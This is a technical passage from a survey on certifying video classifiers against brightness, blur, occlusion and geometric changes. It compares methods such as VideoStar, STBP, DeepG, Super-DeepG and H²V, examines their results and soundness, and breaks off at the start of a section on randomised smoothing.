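The number matches a very small change. Brightening two colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels by one level gives a distance of

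$$\sqrt{2 \times 224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 548.69,$$

which is 548.68 if one drops the remaining decimals. This interpretation is an inference, but it fits the bound's earlier pause at 387.97, which corresponds to one level in one frame. Once the search has tried each of the five frames alone, the nearest remaining change is one level in each of two frames.

If this is right, the bound rules out label changes only when a single frame changes by one level. Brightening all five frames by one level gives a distance of 867.5, which is outside the radius, so the certificate would not cover even the smallest constant brightening that an 8-bit video can store.

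Checking every case could give this network a much larger guarantee, without bounds or Lipschitz constants. If each of the five frames can change by up to five whole levels, with all its pixels changing together, there are $11^5 = 161{,}051$ possible clips. The frame network processes each frame separately, so it only has to run on 11 versions of each frame, or 55 in total. The LSTM can then process all the combinations in 177,155 steps, because clips that start with the same frames share their first steps. This would give an exact answer for grey flicker of up to ±5 levels, including clipping.

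This shortcut works only when brightness changes in whole levels and the clip has few frames. If the three colour channels vary separately, each frame has 1,331 versions and a five-frame clip has about $4\times10^{15}$. Certifying robustness to changes like these requires either bounds or the statistical guarantees from smoothing over random brightness changes.

### VideoStar

*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoStar, which propagates a set of clips through a 3D CNN. VideoStar extends ImageStar, a star set for still images from *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020). The centre of a VideoStar is the original clip, and each direction in which that clip may change is also a clip, called a generator.

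A 3D convolution acts on the centre and each generator separately, adding its constant term only to the centre. The inequalities that limit the generators' coefficients stay the same, so the result is exact. At a ReLU, the method solves two linear programs per neuron to find the lowest and highest input the neuron can receive. If that range includes both negative and positive values, the approximate version of the method introduces a new variable for the neuron's output and confines it to a triangle around the ReLU. The network is certified if no point in the final set gives another class the highest score.

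In this format, a constant brightness change would start with a single generator, a clip filled with ones, although every ReLU whose input can change sign would add another. The published tests instead use L-infinity balls, in which every number in the clip varies separately, so a clip of four grey frames of 28 by 28 pixels starts with 3,136 generators. Tumlin and colleagues name the growth in generators with frame count and frame size as the main limit on the method.

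In the digit test by Tumlin and colleagues, VideoStar certified seven of ten clips whether changes were limited to 1, 2 or 3 levels out of 255, averaging 36 to 38 seconds per clip. It returned "unknown" for the other three because its approximations were too loose. With only ten clips, the true certification rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Neither paper includes a brightness experiment. However, the ball of 3 levels contains every clip that is uniformly brighter or darker by up to 3 levels, as well as every clip with flicker of that size, so the seven certified clips are robust to both changes. The three unknown clips may well be robust to brightness changes, since a proof for one parameter is much easier than one for the whole ball.

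### Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation

*Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) builds the sharing across frames into the perturbation set. Its method, Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), starts from three kinds of constraint on the change $\delta_i$ to each number in the clip. Some changes are limited to $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon_i$, some must be equal ($\delta_i = \delta_j$), and the rest must be zero, for example in frames or regions that the attacker cannot reach.

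The equalities sort the numbers into groups that change together. Let $\tilde\delta_r$ be the change of group $r$, and let $\alpha_{j,r}$ be the sum of the weights that first-layer neuron $j$ gives to the members of that group. If $z_j$ is the neuron's value for the original clip, its exact limits are

$$z_j \pm \sum_r \epsilon_r\,|\alpha_{j,r}|.$$

The formula follows directly from the fact that a linear function on a box is largest at a corner. If the whole clip forms a single group, the formula reduces to $B\,|\sum_i w_i|$, the bound for constant brightening. The formula is tighter than interval bounds only where a neuron has weights of opposite sign within a group.

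STBP has three versions, which differ from the second layer on. STBP-IBP continues with interval bound propagation. STBP-Lipschitz passes the centre of the first-layer box through the rest of the network and bounds how far the output can move from there. If the box has $d$ dimensions and a largest half-width of $r$, the output moves by at most $L\sqrt{d}\,r$, where $L$ is the product of the later layers' Lipschitz constants. With 100,000 first-layer numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 316, so $L$ has to be small to keep the bound tight. According to Varghese and colleagues, this version works well with networks optimised for Lipschitz continuity. STBP-LJ encloses the box in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, runs the rest of the network on random points on the ellipsoid's surface and records the range of the outputs.

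Varghese and colleagues measured how much the exact first layer helps on ten-frame digit videos. They made each pixel change by the same amount in every frame, so a filter's weights at one position add up over time. The first-layer intervals became about 1.2 times narrower, and those in later layers stayed 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower. The gain is modest because each pixel position can still change independently. In a CNN-LSTM, this sharing would not tighten the first layer, because none of that layer's filters combines frames.

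After the first ReLU, STBP-IBP treats all the neurons as independent. Zonotopes would preserve the dependencies between neurons, but Varghese and colleagues reject them, partly because a zonotope for a clip starts with one variable for every pixel value. It needs that many when the pixels vary separately, but for shared changes it needs only one variable per group, and at the first layer it gives the same bounds as their formula.

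### Results on UCF101

The full-resolution 3D CNN of Varghese and colleagues reaches only 50.84% accuracy on UCF101. For their certificates, they use five of the 101 classes and shrink the frames to 32 by 32 pixels. In this setting, a 3D CNN with two convolutional layers classifies 74.41% of the 30-frame clips correctly. The table gives its certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP combines interval and linear bounds, and the patch version of STBP confines the change to a small region.

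| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.03% | 26.36% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0% | 0% | 2.07% | 49.93% | 63.48% |
| STBP-Lipschitz | 0% | 7.3% | 18.36% | 48.6% | 67.3% |
| STBP-Lipschitz, patch | 2.6% | 12.3% | 19.36% | 61.9% | 71.81% |

At ε = 0.001, STBP-Lipschitz certifies almost nine times as many clips as CROWN-IBP, but at ε = 0.0001 it certifies slightly fewer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a clip by one grey level takes ε = 0.0039, so 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. Only the first two columns of the table use an ε large enough to cover a full level. At ε = 0.01, the better of the two STBP versions certifies about one clip in eight.

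The rows may not all refer to the same perturbation set. With any method, it is easier to prove robustness to changes in a small patch than to changes across the whole frame. On data from Udacity's self-driving car project, a similar network predicts one of three steering directions with 84.24% accuracy. At ε = 0.01, STBP-Lipschitz certifies none of these clips without the patch restriction, but certifies every correctly classified clip with it. The table gives no patch size for either dataset, although the study covers sizes from 1 to 10. Part of the improvement over intervals and CROWN-IBP may therefore come from proving a weaker guarantee.

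The paper does not test brightening all pixels together. If the row without patches covers changes that are equal across frames but can differ between pixels, each clip has 3,072 free parameters. Constant brightening is a special case of these changes, so that row's certificates would also apply to it up to the same ε, but the patch certificates would not.

### The comparison with VideoStar

Varghese and colleagues compare STBP with VideoStar on 16-frame clips made from photographs of German traffic signs. They took the VideoStar figures from Sasaki and colleagues and followed the same protocol with 215 clips.

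| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoStar, clips verified | 91.16% | 74.88% | 57.21% |
| VideoStar, seconds per clip | 222 | 460 | 1,044 |
| STBP-LJ, clips counted as robust | 99.98% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| STBP-LJ, seconds per clip | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

STBP-LJ classifies random samples and misses any label change between them, so it is not sound, and this is not a comparison of two verifiers. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the sampling version an empirical reference. They write that the two sound versions handle the same problems at comparable or lower runtime, but the comparison includes no results from either version.

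A small number of samples can miss most of the possible change. The digit experiment uses 75 points per clip. If a score depends linearly and equally on 10,000 first-layer numbers, the largest change among 75 random points on the ellipsoid is typically about 2.4% of the largest possible within the box. An attack that follows the gradient would find a far larger change.

Even unlimited sampling would not fully solve the problem. The soundness theorem for STBP-LJ assumes that the samples capture everything that happens on the ellipsoid's surface, and its proof claims that the extreme outputs always occur there. This claim is false for ReLU networks, so the theorem fails even when its assumption holds. For example, a ReLU network can compute $-\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z) = -|z|$, which is largest at the centre, and samples from the surface miss that point.

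The two methods also ran on different networks, with reported accuracies of 71.23% for STBP and 87.5% for VideoStar. The perturbation sets may differ too, since the comparison's description of STBP emphasises changes shared across frames. The 99.98% figure cannot be a simple proportion of the 215 clips, because a single failure would lower the share to 99.53%. It could be an average over several runs, but the paper does not mention any.

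At the same ε, shared perturbations are a weaker threat model than independent ones, because they are a special case and leave the attacker fewer options. Varghese and colleagues also argue that their certified ε values are small because shared perturbations are a "richer threat model", but they note in their discussion of related work that the attack may be weaker. Their other explanations are more plausible. A video has more numbers to vary than an image, and 3D convolutions can make the bounds looser.

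### Occlusion

Wu and Kwiatkowska also mention camera occlusion, in which something blocks part of the view. Dirt on a lens covers the same pixels with the same values in every frame, so it is a shared change. A sticker on a passing car moves across the picture, so the equalities in the perturbation set have to follow it from frame to frame. Varghese and colleagues designed ST-Bench, a set of verification problems published with STBP, for this kind of attack. The object detector YOLOv12 draws boxes around the objects in each frame and tracks them through the clip, and ST-Bench confines the changes to these boxes.

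These tests use much smaller pixel changes than real occlusion can cause. An opaque object can turn a covered pixel from black to white, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest ε in the table for UCF101 is 0.1, where the patch version certifies 2.6% of clips. Its certificates at 0.001 cover only faint changes inside a patch, not changes as large as a sticker can cause.

Testing every case is again possible for simple occlusions. A black square of 20 by 20 pixels has 42,025 possible positions in a frame of 224 by 224. If the square stays still throughout the clip, each position gives one altered clip, and testing them all would take about 25 minutes at the 28 trials per second of Wu's gradient estimate. If the square may have any texture, each position has 1,200 free colour values, and only a proof over a continuous set can cover every case.

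### Blur and other changes as extra layers

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form a kernel, which is usually the same across the whole frame. Early work on images checked one kernel at a time. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses the fact that kernel sizes are whole numbers, so an image has only finitely many blurred versions. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels allows 223 square kernels, from 2 by 2 up to the full frame, and running the network on all the blurred versions determines whether any of these blurs changes its prediction.

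Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make the set continuous by letting the kernel vary linearly with a parameter. Let $K$ be a blur kernel and $K*V$ the blurred clip. If the kernel moves from one that leaves the clip unchanged towards $K$ as $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the result is

$$V + z\,(K*V - V), \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

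This set has the same form as the brightness set, with $K*V - V$ in place of the clip of ones. Any method that works for one brightness parameter therefore works here too, including star sets with a single generator. The result lies between two valid clips, so every pixel value stays in the valid range. The same methods cover motion blur if $K$ averages over neighbouring frames instead of neighbouring pixels.

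The set contains mixtures of a sharp clip and a blurred one, which are not quite what a lens produces as it goes out of focus. For example, a three-pixel average turns a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 255 and 255 into 0, 85, 170 and 255. The halfway mixture, which averages the sharp and blurred rows, is 0, 42.5, 212.5 and 255. A lens that is half as far out of focus spreads the light over a smaller area, so its picture may not be in the set.

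A more exact model of the lens can be too complicated for a verification tool. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on a wildfire detector, therefore trains a second network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur function. This network takes four numbers describing the target's position, spread and intensity, and passes its output to the detector. The tool then verifies the two networks as one. The study considers the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. That may be true, but the proof covers only the imitated blur. Extending it to the manufacturer's function would require a proven bound on the imitation error over all four parameters. Errors up to that bound could then be added to the perturbation set as noise.

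*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the idea of extra layers into a method called VeriS. It covers linear changes whose rule is the same at every position and those whose rule varies with position. For each problem, VeriS builds a small network that computes the altered input from the parameters of the change, and joins it to the front of the classifier. For brightness, this added network could be one layer that adds its input $b$ to every stored pixel value. The combined network then has one input, between $-B$ and $B$, and an ordinary verification tool can be run on it. In the paper's tests, existing tools used with VeriS verified 78% of 5,508 problems from image classification, audio processing and healthcare.

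They did not test video, but the construction applies to it directly. For constant brightening, the added layers for all frames take the same $b$ as input, and for flicker each frame has its own $b$. The tool still has to handle the classifier after those layers, including the products of the gates as well as the ReLUs if it is a CNN-LSTM. It also has to keep track of $b$ beyond the added layers, because replacing the altered pixels with separate intervals turns the problem back into the original one of independent noise.

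## Rotation and other geometric transformations

Rotating every frame by the same angle has one free parameter, like a constant brightening. Brightening moves a clip along a straight line in pixel space, but rotation moves it along a curve with bends and kinks. Bound propagation works with straight lines, so a proof for rotation first has to enclose this curve.

### How a pixel's value depends on the angle

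To rotate a frame, a program goes through the pixels of the new frame and works out where each one came from. For a frame of $n$ by $n$ pixels that rotates by an angle $\theta$ about its centre, the new pixel at $(i,j)$ takes its value from the old position

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & \sin\theta\\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} i-\tfrac n2\\ j-\tfrac n2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac n2\\ \tfrac n2\end{pmatrix}.$$

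This position usually falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation. It weights the four surrounding pixels by products of horizontal and vertical distances, both of which depend on $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. When the position crosses into the next cell of the grid, the program averages a different set of four pixels. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that the interpolated value is continuous there, but its slope can change abruptly.

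Suppose a black frame contains a white horizontal line one pixel thick. Consider a pixel that is 100 pixels to the right of the centre and two pixels above the line. As the frame rotates, the position that supplies this pixel's value moves down by about 1.75 pixels per degree. The pixel stays black up to 0.57°, turns white at 1.15° and is black again from 1.72°. A pixel ten pixels from the centre would need about ten times the angle to go through the same changes.

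Clipping also causes kinks when brightness changes, but in a stored clip they all fall on whole brightness levels, so ten pieces were enough for a range of ±5. In a rotating frame, the 50,176 pixels have kinks at different angles, so splitting the range into a few pieces can't make every pixel's curve straight within each piece. Using a separate interval for each pixel also works poorly, because over a range of 2° the interval for the pixel in the example runs from black to white, as do those for many other pixels near sharp edges.

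When a square frame is rotated by 5°, about 4% of the result, at the corners, comes from outside the original picture. A program may fill this area with black, but a tilted camera would have recorded more of the scene. A certificate for black corners therefore strictly covers an edit of the clip, not a tilt of the camera. Cropping can avoid the difference for small angles. If a classifier uses the central 224 by 224 pixels of a 320 by 240 UCF101 frame, the original recording supplies every pixel for rotations up to about 4.2°.

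### Tilted cameras and turning cameras

Optical flow responds very differently to a camera that is tilted throughout the clip than to one that turns while recording. If every frame rotates by the same angle $\varphi$, every flow vector turns by $\varphi$ and keeps its length. A tilt of 2° changes a 10-pixel vector by only 0.35 pixels. But the whole field also rotates, so a given grid position may now belong to a different object. In a motionless clip, all the vectors stay zero, so the flow distance is 0 at any tilt.

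A flow certificate does not cover a fixed tilt, because the remapping keeps the original first frame and the tilt changes it. Even a tilt of a hundredth of a degree lies outside the perturbation set.

If the camera turns between two frames, each pixel gains a movement at right angles to the line from the centre, proportional to its distance $r$ from there. For a small angle of $\omega$ radians, the added vector has length $\omega r$. The coordinates of a 224 by 224 grid run from −111.5 to 111.5 in each direction, and the squares of these 224 numbers add up to 936,600. The L2 norm of the added flow is therefore

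$$\omega\sqrt{2\times 224\times 936{,}600}\;\approx\;20{,}484\,\omega.$$

A rotation of one degree gives a distance of about 357. Wu and Kwiatkowska do not express their flow bounds as angles, but dividing the bounds by 357 gives approximate angles. For the HammerThrow clip, the lower bound of 52.95 corresponds to a rotation of about 0.15° in one flow, and the upper bound of 5,670.31 to about 16°. For FloorGymnastics, the lower and upper bounds correspond to about 0.41° and 5.9°.

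The conversion assumes that the flow is measured in pixels and that the norm includes both components of each vector. Wu and Kwiatkowska's definition indexes only one entry per pixel. If the norm included only the horizontal component, 52.95 would correspond to 0.21°. Other camera movements can be converted in the same way. Enlarging the picture by a fraction $s$ moves each pixel outwards by $sr$, which has the same norm as a rotation by $s$ radians, so 52.95 corresponds to a zoom of 0.26%. It also corresponds to a sideways shift of 0.24 pixels.

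All these figures are for a change to a single flow. In the version of the remapping that builds each frame from the original previous frame, adding a rotation to one flow tilts only one frame. Tilting all four later frames of a five-frame clip by the same angle requires changing all four flows, which doubles the norm and halves the angle the bound covers to 0.07°. For a camera that keeps turning, the added rotations would have to grow from $\omega$ to $4\omega$. The norm is then $\sqrt{1+4+9+16}\approx 5.5$ times as large, so the bound covers a turn of 0.03° per frame, or 0.11° by the end of the clip.

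These angles are too small to matter for a hand-held camera, and the search did not establish the bound for every change of flow. The upper bound comes from a clip with irregular flow changes, so it does not show that a 16° rotation changes the label. The network might fail at 3° or withstand 30°. Running it on clips rotated in steps of a tenth of a degree would give a quick indication of where it fails.

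### Flips, quarter turns and network invariances

Wu and Kwiatkowska show a horizontal flip of a gymnastics clip and a rotation of a swimming clip as possible extensions of their method. They write that such changes "form a group" and that the method would have to be extended to handle them, for example by using the network's invariances. In a group, making two changes in a row has the same effect as a single change in the set, and each change can be undone. For example, two flips restore the original, and rotations by 10° and 20° add up to one by 30°.

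The group structure can hardly be the main obstacle, because brightness changes also form a group as long as no pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value, and their search handles brightness. The search could include a move that rotates a whole frame by a small angle, just as it has one that brightens a whole frame, but the proof would still need to bound what happens at angles between the steps. A flip would not need such a bound, but it cannot be divided into small steps.

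One run of the classifier on a flipped clip shows whether the label stays the same, so no search is needed. Rotations of square frames by 90°, 180° and 270° are equally simple to check because they only rearrange pixels. Combined with flips, they give seven altered clips.

Whether a geometric transformation should leave the label unchanged depends on the task. Large rotations are rare in action videos because cameras and people are normally upright, while the same movement often occurs both to the left and to the right. However, Something-Something V2 has separate classes for pushing an object from left to right and from right to left, so a horizontal flip can change the correct label.

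A network can also be built to ignore flips. If $s(V)$ is its list of class scores and $\bar V$ the mirrored clip, one can use the average

$$\tfrac12\bigl(s(V)+s(\bar V)\bigr).$$

If a classifier averages its scores for a clip and the flipped copy, flipping the clip only swaps the two terms, so the average is the same for every clip. For quarter turns, the average has four terms, one for each orientation. Equivariant networks get the same guarantee from their layers. Flipping or turning the input transforms the features in a corresponding way, and a final pooling step removes the difference.

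In a CNN-LSTM, the effect of this pooling depends on where it takes place. If the frame network gives mirrored frames the same features, flipping any selection of frames cannot change the label. But a person crossing the picture from left to right then produces the same sequence of features as one crossing symmetrically from right to left, so the LSTM's output is the same for both. Averaging the final scores instead preserves the direction of motion within each of the two runs, but the combined classifier still gives both directions the same label.

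For other angles, interpolation and the frame's corners prevent an exact guarantee. Rotating a frame twice by 10° blurs it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 20°. Averaging over 36 angles in steps of 10° would therefore give approximate invariance at those angles and no guarantee between them. Training on rotated or flipped clips does not guarantee invariance either. G-Research's *NeurIPS paper reviews 2025 #5* (2026), discussing a paper by Manolache, Chamon and Niepert, notes that a sufficiently flexible model is not guaranteed to learn a symmetry even when the data have it perfectly.

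### Enclosing the curve between lines

For a continuous range of angles, DeepG, published by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines,

$$\underline a\,\theta+\underline b\;\le\;p(\theta)\;\le\;\overline a\,\theta+\overline b,$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the value of the pixel after a rotation by $\theta$. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lines in three steps.

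1. The program rotates the image by a number of sampled angles. For each pixel, a linear program finds the line that lies above all the sampled values and is as close to them as possible on average. It finds a line below them in the same way.
2. The fitted lines may cut through the curve between the samples, so the program computes a Lipschitz constant for the gap between line and curve.
3. It divides the range into short pieces, measures the gap in the middle of each and allows for the most that the gap can change before the end of the piece. It then moves the line far enough to cover the worst case.

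The pixel that turns from black (0) to white (1) and back within 2° has a value of 0.745 at 1°. If 1° is one of the sampled angles, the fitted upper line could be $0.745\,\theta$. At the curve's peak, at 1.15°, this line is at 0.854, which is 0.146 too low. The curve changes by at most 1.745 per degree and the line by 0.745, so the gap between them changes by at most 2.49 per degree. With 250 pieces, every angle is within 0.004° of the middle of its piece, and the gap can change by at most 0.01 over that distance. Raising the line by 0.146 + 0.01 = 0.156 therefore makes it a valid upper bound at every angle. With a single piece, the program would have to allow for a change of 2.49, which is more than the range from black to white.

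This Lipschitz constant applies to a known formula for the pixel, not to the network. A program can bound it from the picture, which avoids the difficulty that Wu and Kwiatkowska's method has with the VGG16-LSTM. Every pixel then has bounds that are linear in $\theta$, and a method such as CROWN can propagate them through the network as it would for brightness. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds acts like a small amount of independent noise in each pixel.

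Cohen and colleagues compare this with two other approaches. Semantify-NN and FGV bound each sine, cosine and maximum in the rotation formula separately. This is much faster, but the errors of the separate bounds accumulate.

Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side of the curve. The upper bound at each angle is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines. In the example, a second upper line could fall from 1 at the peak to 0 at 2°. A single ideal upper line is on average 0.59 above the curve, while the bound from two lines is 0.21 above it. Their method fits each line to its own part of the range, but requires upper lines to stay above all the samples and lower lines to stay below them.

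Adding lines tightens the bounds only up to a point, because the region between them is always convex. The upper bound therefore cannot follow a curve that falls and then rises again. Here the lower bound stays at 0 however many lines the method uses, because the pixel is black at both ends of the range. Batten and colleagues report that their method resolved up to 32% more verification cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier approaches. But a verifier that accepts only one line on each side cannot use the extra lines. Cohen and colleagues also write that the mixed-integer solver behind the method has difficulty handling large networks.

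### Super-DeepG

Cutting the range of angles into smaller intervals, as for brightness, is a simpler way to tighten the bounds, but DeepG was too slow to make much use of it. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces the linear program with a direct formula. The best line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise it could be moved closer. Super-DeepG tries each sample as the point of contact, calculates the best slope for it and keeps the best result. It can do this for all pixels at once on a graphics card. In the third step, it uses equal pieces from the start instead of repeatedly splitting the worst one.

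The table gives results for rotation on the first 100 test images of each dataset. DeepG and Super-DeepG certified the same share of images in all three cases.

| Images | Angles | Interval | Correct without rotation | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
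| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

With intervals of 1°, both programs certified every MNIST image that the network had classified correctly. The size of the intervals mattered more than the number of lines. With intervals of 6°, Batten and colleagues' method certified 91% of the MNIST images, five points more than Super-DeepG, but Super-DeepG overtook it with intervals of 1°. Super-DeepG was 527 times as fast as DeepG in the second row and 315 times as fast in the third. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card. Cohen and colleagues note that their DeepG times are longer than those in the original DeepG paper.

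Super-DeepG also handles shifts and scaling. A shift has two parameters, so the bounds on each pixel are planes instead of lines. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, Super-DeepG and DeepG both certified 98% of MNIST images, but DeepG took 461 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 1.34. For scaling on CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 75% of images and DeepG certified 69%.

Training strongly affects these results. On CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically for FGV, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of 10,000 images at ±10°, in about a second each. On the network in the table, which had no such training, FGV never certified more than 23%, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree.

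TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images, 64 pixels on each side. On a network without geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5° in either direction. It split the range into 500 intervals of 0.02° and took 3.73 seconds per image. FGV certified 10% before it ran out of memory.

In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, the same angle moves the pixels near the edge about 3.5 times as far. Keeping the movement within each interval the same would take about 1,750 intervals instead of 500. For a fixed tilt, this number does not grow with the number of frames, because all frames share one angle. A camera that turns at a steady rate also has one parameter, the rate, but the last of five frames rotates four times as far as the second and needs correspondingly shorter intervals. A shaking camera has a separate angle for each frame. Combining 1,750 intervals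 in each of five frames gives about $1.6\times10^{16}$ cases, so a proof would have to merge intervals, which loosens the bounds.

### Camera movements in three dimensions

Rotating the picture about its centre corresponds to a camera that rolls about its line of sight. A person holding a camera also pans it sideways and tips it up and down. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the piecewise linear method to these movements. A homography is a map between two pictures that keeps straight lines straight but may change their angles and lengths, as a change of perspective does. For a pan by an angle $\psi$, the value of the new pixel at $(u,v)$ comes from the old horizontal position

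$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

where $x_c$ is the centre and $f$ the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 200 pixels, a pan of 1° moves the middle of the picture by 3.5 pixels and the edges by somewhat more. A roll of 1° leaves the centre where it is and moves the corners by 2.8 pixels.

The new difficulty is that the denominator can reach zero within the range of angles. The position then goes to infinity and no Lipschitz constant exists, so the range has to exclude such angles. The procedure is otherwise the same as before. Durand and colleagues report bounds up to 7% tighter than in the earlier work and computing times up to 89% shorter.

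Their method mostly suits flat objects, such as traffic signs and runway markings, because when a camera changes position, nearby things shift more in the image than distant ones. They point out that if the camera turns without changing position, the formula is correct for any scene. It would therefore apply to much of the shake in hand-held video. Their tests use still images, and one of the tested classifiers checks whether a runway is visible.

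### Searching for the worst angle

Attacks on video classifiers began to include geometric changes in 2021. Mu and colleagues published an attack that combines added noise with a spatial transformation, which moves pixels, and applies both to a small number of frames. Because it uses the two together, its success does not show how much rotation alone it would take to change a clip's label. GEO-TRAP, another attack from that year, rotates, scales or shifts the noise pattern that the attacker adds, not the video itself. This reduces the number of values the attacker has to search for.

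A search over angles can become a proof if the lead of the correct class cannot change too quickly. Suppose the lead changes by at most $L$ per degree, and the classifier gives leads of $m_1$ and $m_2$ at two angles that are $d$ degrees apart. Anywhere between them, the lead is at least

$$\tfrac12\,(m_1+m_2-L\,d).$$

If the leads at two angles 2° apart are 3 and 4, and $L=1.5$, the lead never falls below 2 between them, so two runs of the network certify all the angles in between. If $L=4$, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the search has to test more angles.

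Wang, Xu and colleagues use a search of this general kind in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023). Their program, GeoRobust, adds a module before the classifier that rotates, scales or shifts the image, and searches for the worst-case combination of these changes. It treats the classifier as a black box, so its running time depends on how long one run of the classifier takes, not on how well bounds pass through the layers. GeoRobust can therefore handle much larger networks than DeepG.

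Wang and colleagues base the search on a global optimisation method from 1993 and prove that, if the network is Lipschitz continuous, the search converges to the worst combination as the number of runs grows. A guarantee after 1,000 runs also requires knowing how much lower the lead could be at untried combinations, which again requires a large enough constant.

Varghese and colleagues argue that a method whose description matches GeoRobust cannot guarantee soundness, because nobody can test all possible geometric transformations. This argument is too broad, since the formula above covers infinitely many angles after two runs, provided $L$ is right. The objection does apply if the program estimates $L$ from the runs it has made, because a sharp drop between two tested angles would not show up in the estimate.

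### H²V and the Hilbert curve

When a transformation has several parameters, such as an angle, a scale and two shifts, a search also needs a rule for dividing a space of several dimensions. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, NeurIPS 2025) introduces H²V, which reduces this to a search along one line. The line is a Hilbert curve, which is folded so that it passes through every point of a square or a box. To draw it in a square, one divides the square into four, visits the quarters in order, and repeats this within each quarter without end. Each point on the line stands for one combination of parameter values.

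Points that are close together on the line are close together in the box, but distances grow faster than they would along a straight path. Let $m(t)$ be the lead at position $t$ on the line and $k$ the number of parameters. The lead then satisfies a Hölder bound,

$$|m(s)-m(t)|\;\le\;H\,|s-t|^{1/k},$$

with a constant $H$ in place of the Lipschitz constant. With one parameter this is the ordinary Lipschitz bound. With two, testing points four times as close together only halves the possible drop between them, and with four parameters the points have to be 16 times as close. The curve makes the search simpler to organise, but the number of runs in the worst case still grows with each parameter, as it would for a grid.

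H²V refines its estimate of the constant as it collects results, and uses that estimate to compute a lower bound on the lead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could settle on a local minimum and wrongly certify a network as robust. They identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and use heuristics to reduce the risk where these conditions do not hold.

In their tests on many problems from VNN-COMP and from SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, H²V validated nothing incorrectly. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but a proof for a particular clip still depends on the soundness conditions. When those conditions aren't met, H²V's results are best read as a thorough search that found no counterexample. Cohen and colleagues accept only deterministic, sound guarantees and set aside a method they class as unsound, apparently H²V.

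H²V works on networks far too large for bound propagation. Zhang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet classifiers from ResNet34 to ResNet152 and on vision transformers. They also applied it to large 3D networks that classify long sequences of frames from Kinetics and UCF101, and describe this as the first validation of such networks against geometric changes. Long clips are less of a problem for H²V than for VideoStar, where the number of generators grows with every frame. If all frames share the same rotation, a longer clip takes more time to classify but adds no parameter to the search.

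### A fixed tilt of the VGG16-LSTM

None of these methods seems to have produced a rotation certificate for a CNN-LSTM. DeepG and its successors have results for still images, and Zhang and colleagues' video results are for 3D networks. H²V is the only method for geometric changes to video classifiers that Varghese and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. A black-box search would run on a CNN-LSTM without modification, but a certificate would still need a proven constant.

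Rotating a 224 by 224 frame by 1° moves its pixels by a root mean square distance of about 1.6 pixels. If the values change by about 10 levels per pixel along the direction of movement, a typical value changes by 16 levels. Over the 752,640 values in a clip of five colour frames, this gives a rough estimate of 13,800 for the L2 distance per degree.

Suppose the scores are class probabilities and the Lipschitz constants of any two classes add up to at most 0.019 per unit of pixel distance, the value the HammerThrow bound would require if flow and pixel distances were equal. The lead can then change by at most 262 per degree. With leads close to 1, the tested angles can be up to 0.0076° apart, so covering ±5° takes about 1,300 runs. This would take less than a minute at 28 runs per second, the rate of Wu's gradient estimate.

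The provable constant will be much larger. If layer-by-layer bounds made it 8,192 times too high, the factor from the earlier interval example for VGG16, the search would need nearly 11 million runs, which would take about four and a half days. That is slow but possible for one clip and one shared angle. With two angles, the same spacing would require more than $10^{14}$ runs.

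## Certificates from randomly transformed copies

A search over angles proves robustness only with a bound on how fast the network's scores change, which is hard to obtain for a CNN-LSTM. Randomised smoothing avoids the need for this bound by building a new, smoothed classifier from the network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a clip, transforms each by a random amount, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most frequent label. If the clip gets slightly brighter, most of its random copies are ones the original clip could also have produced, so the share of votes for each label can change only a little.

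### From votes to a radius

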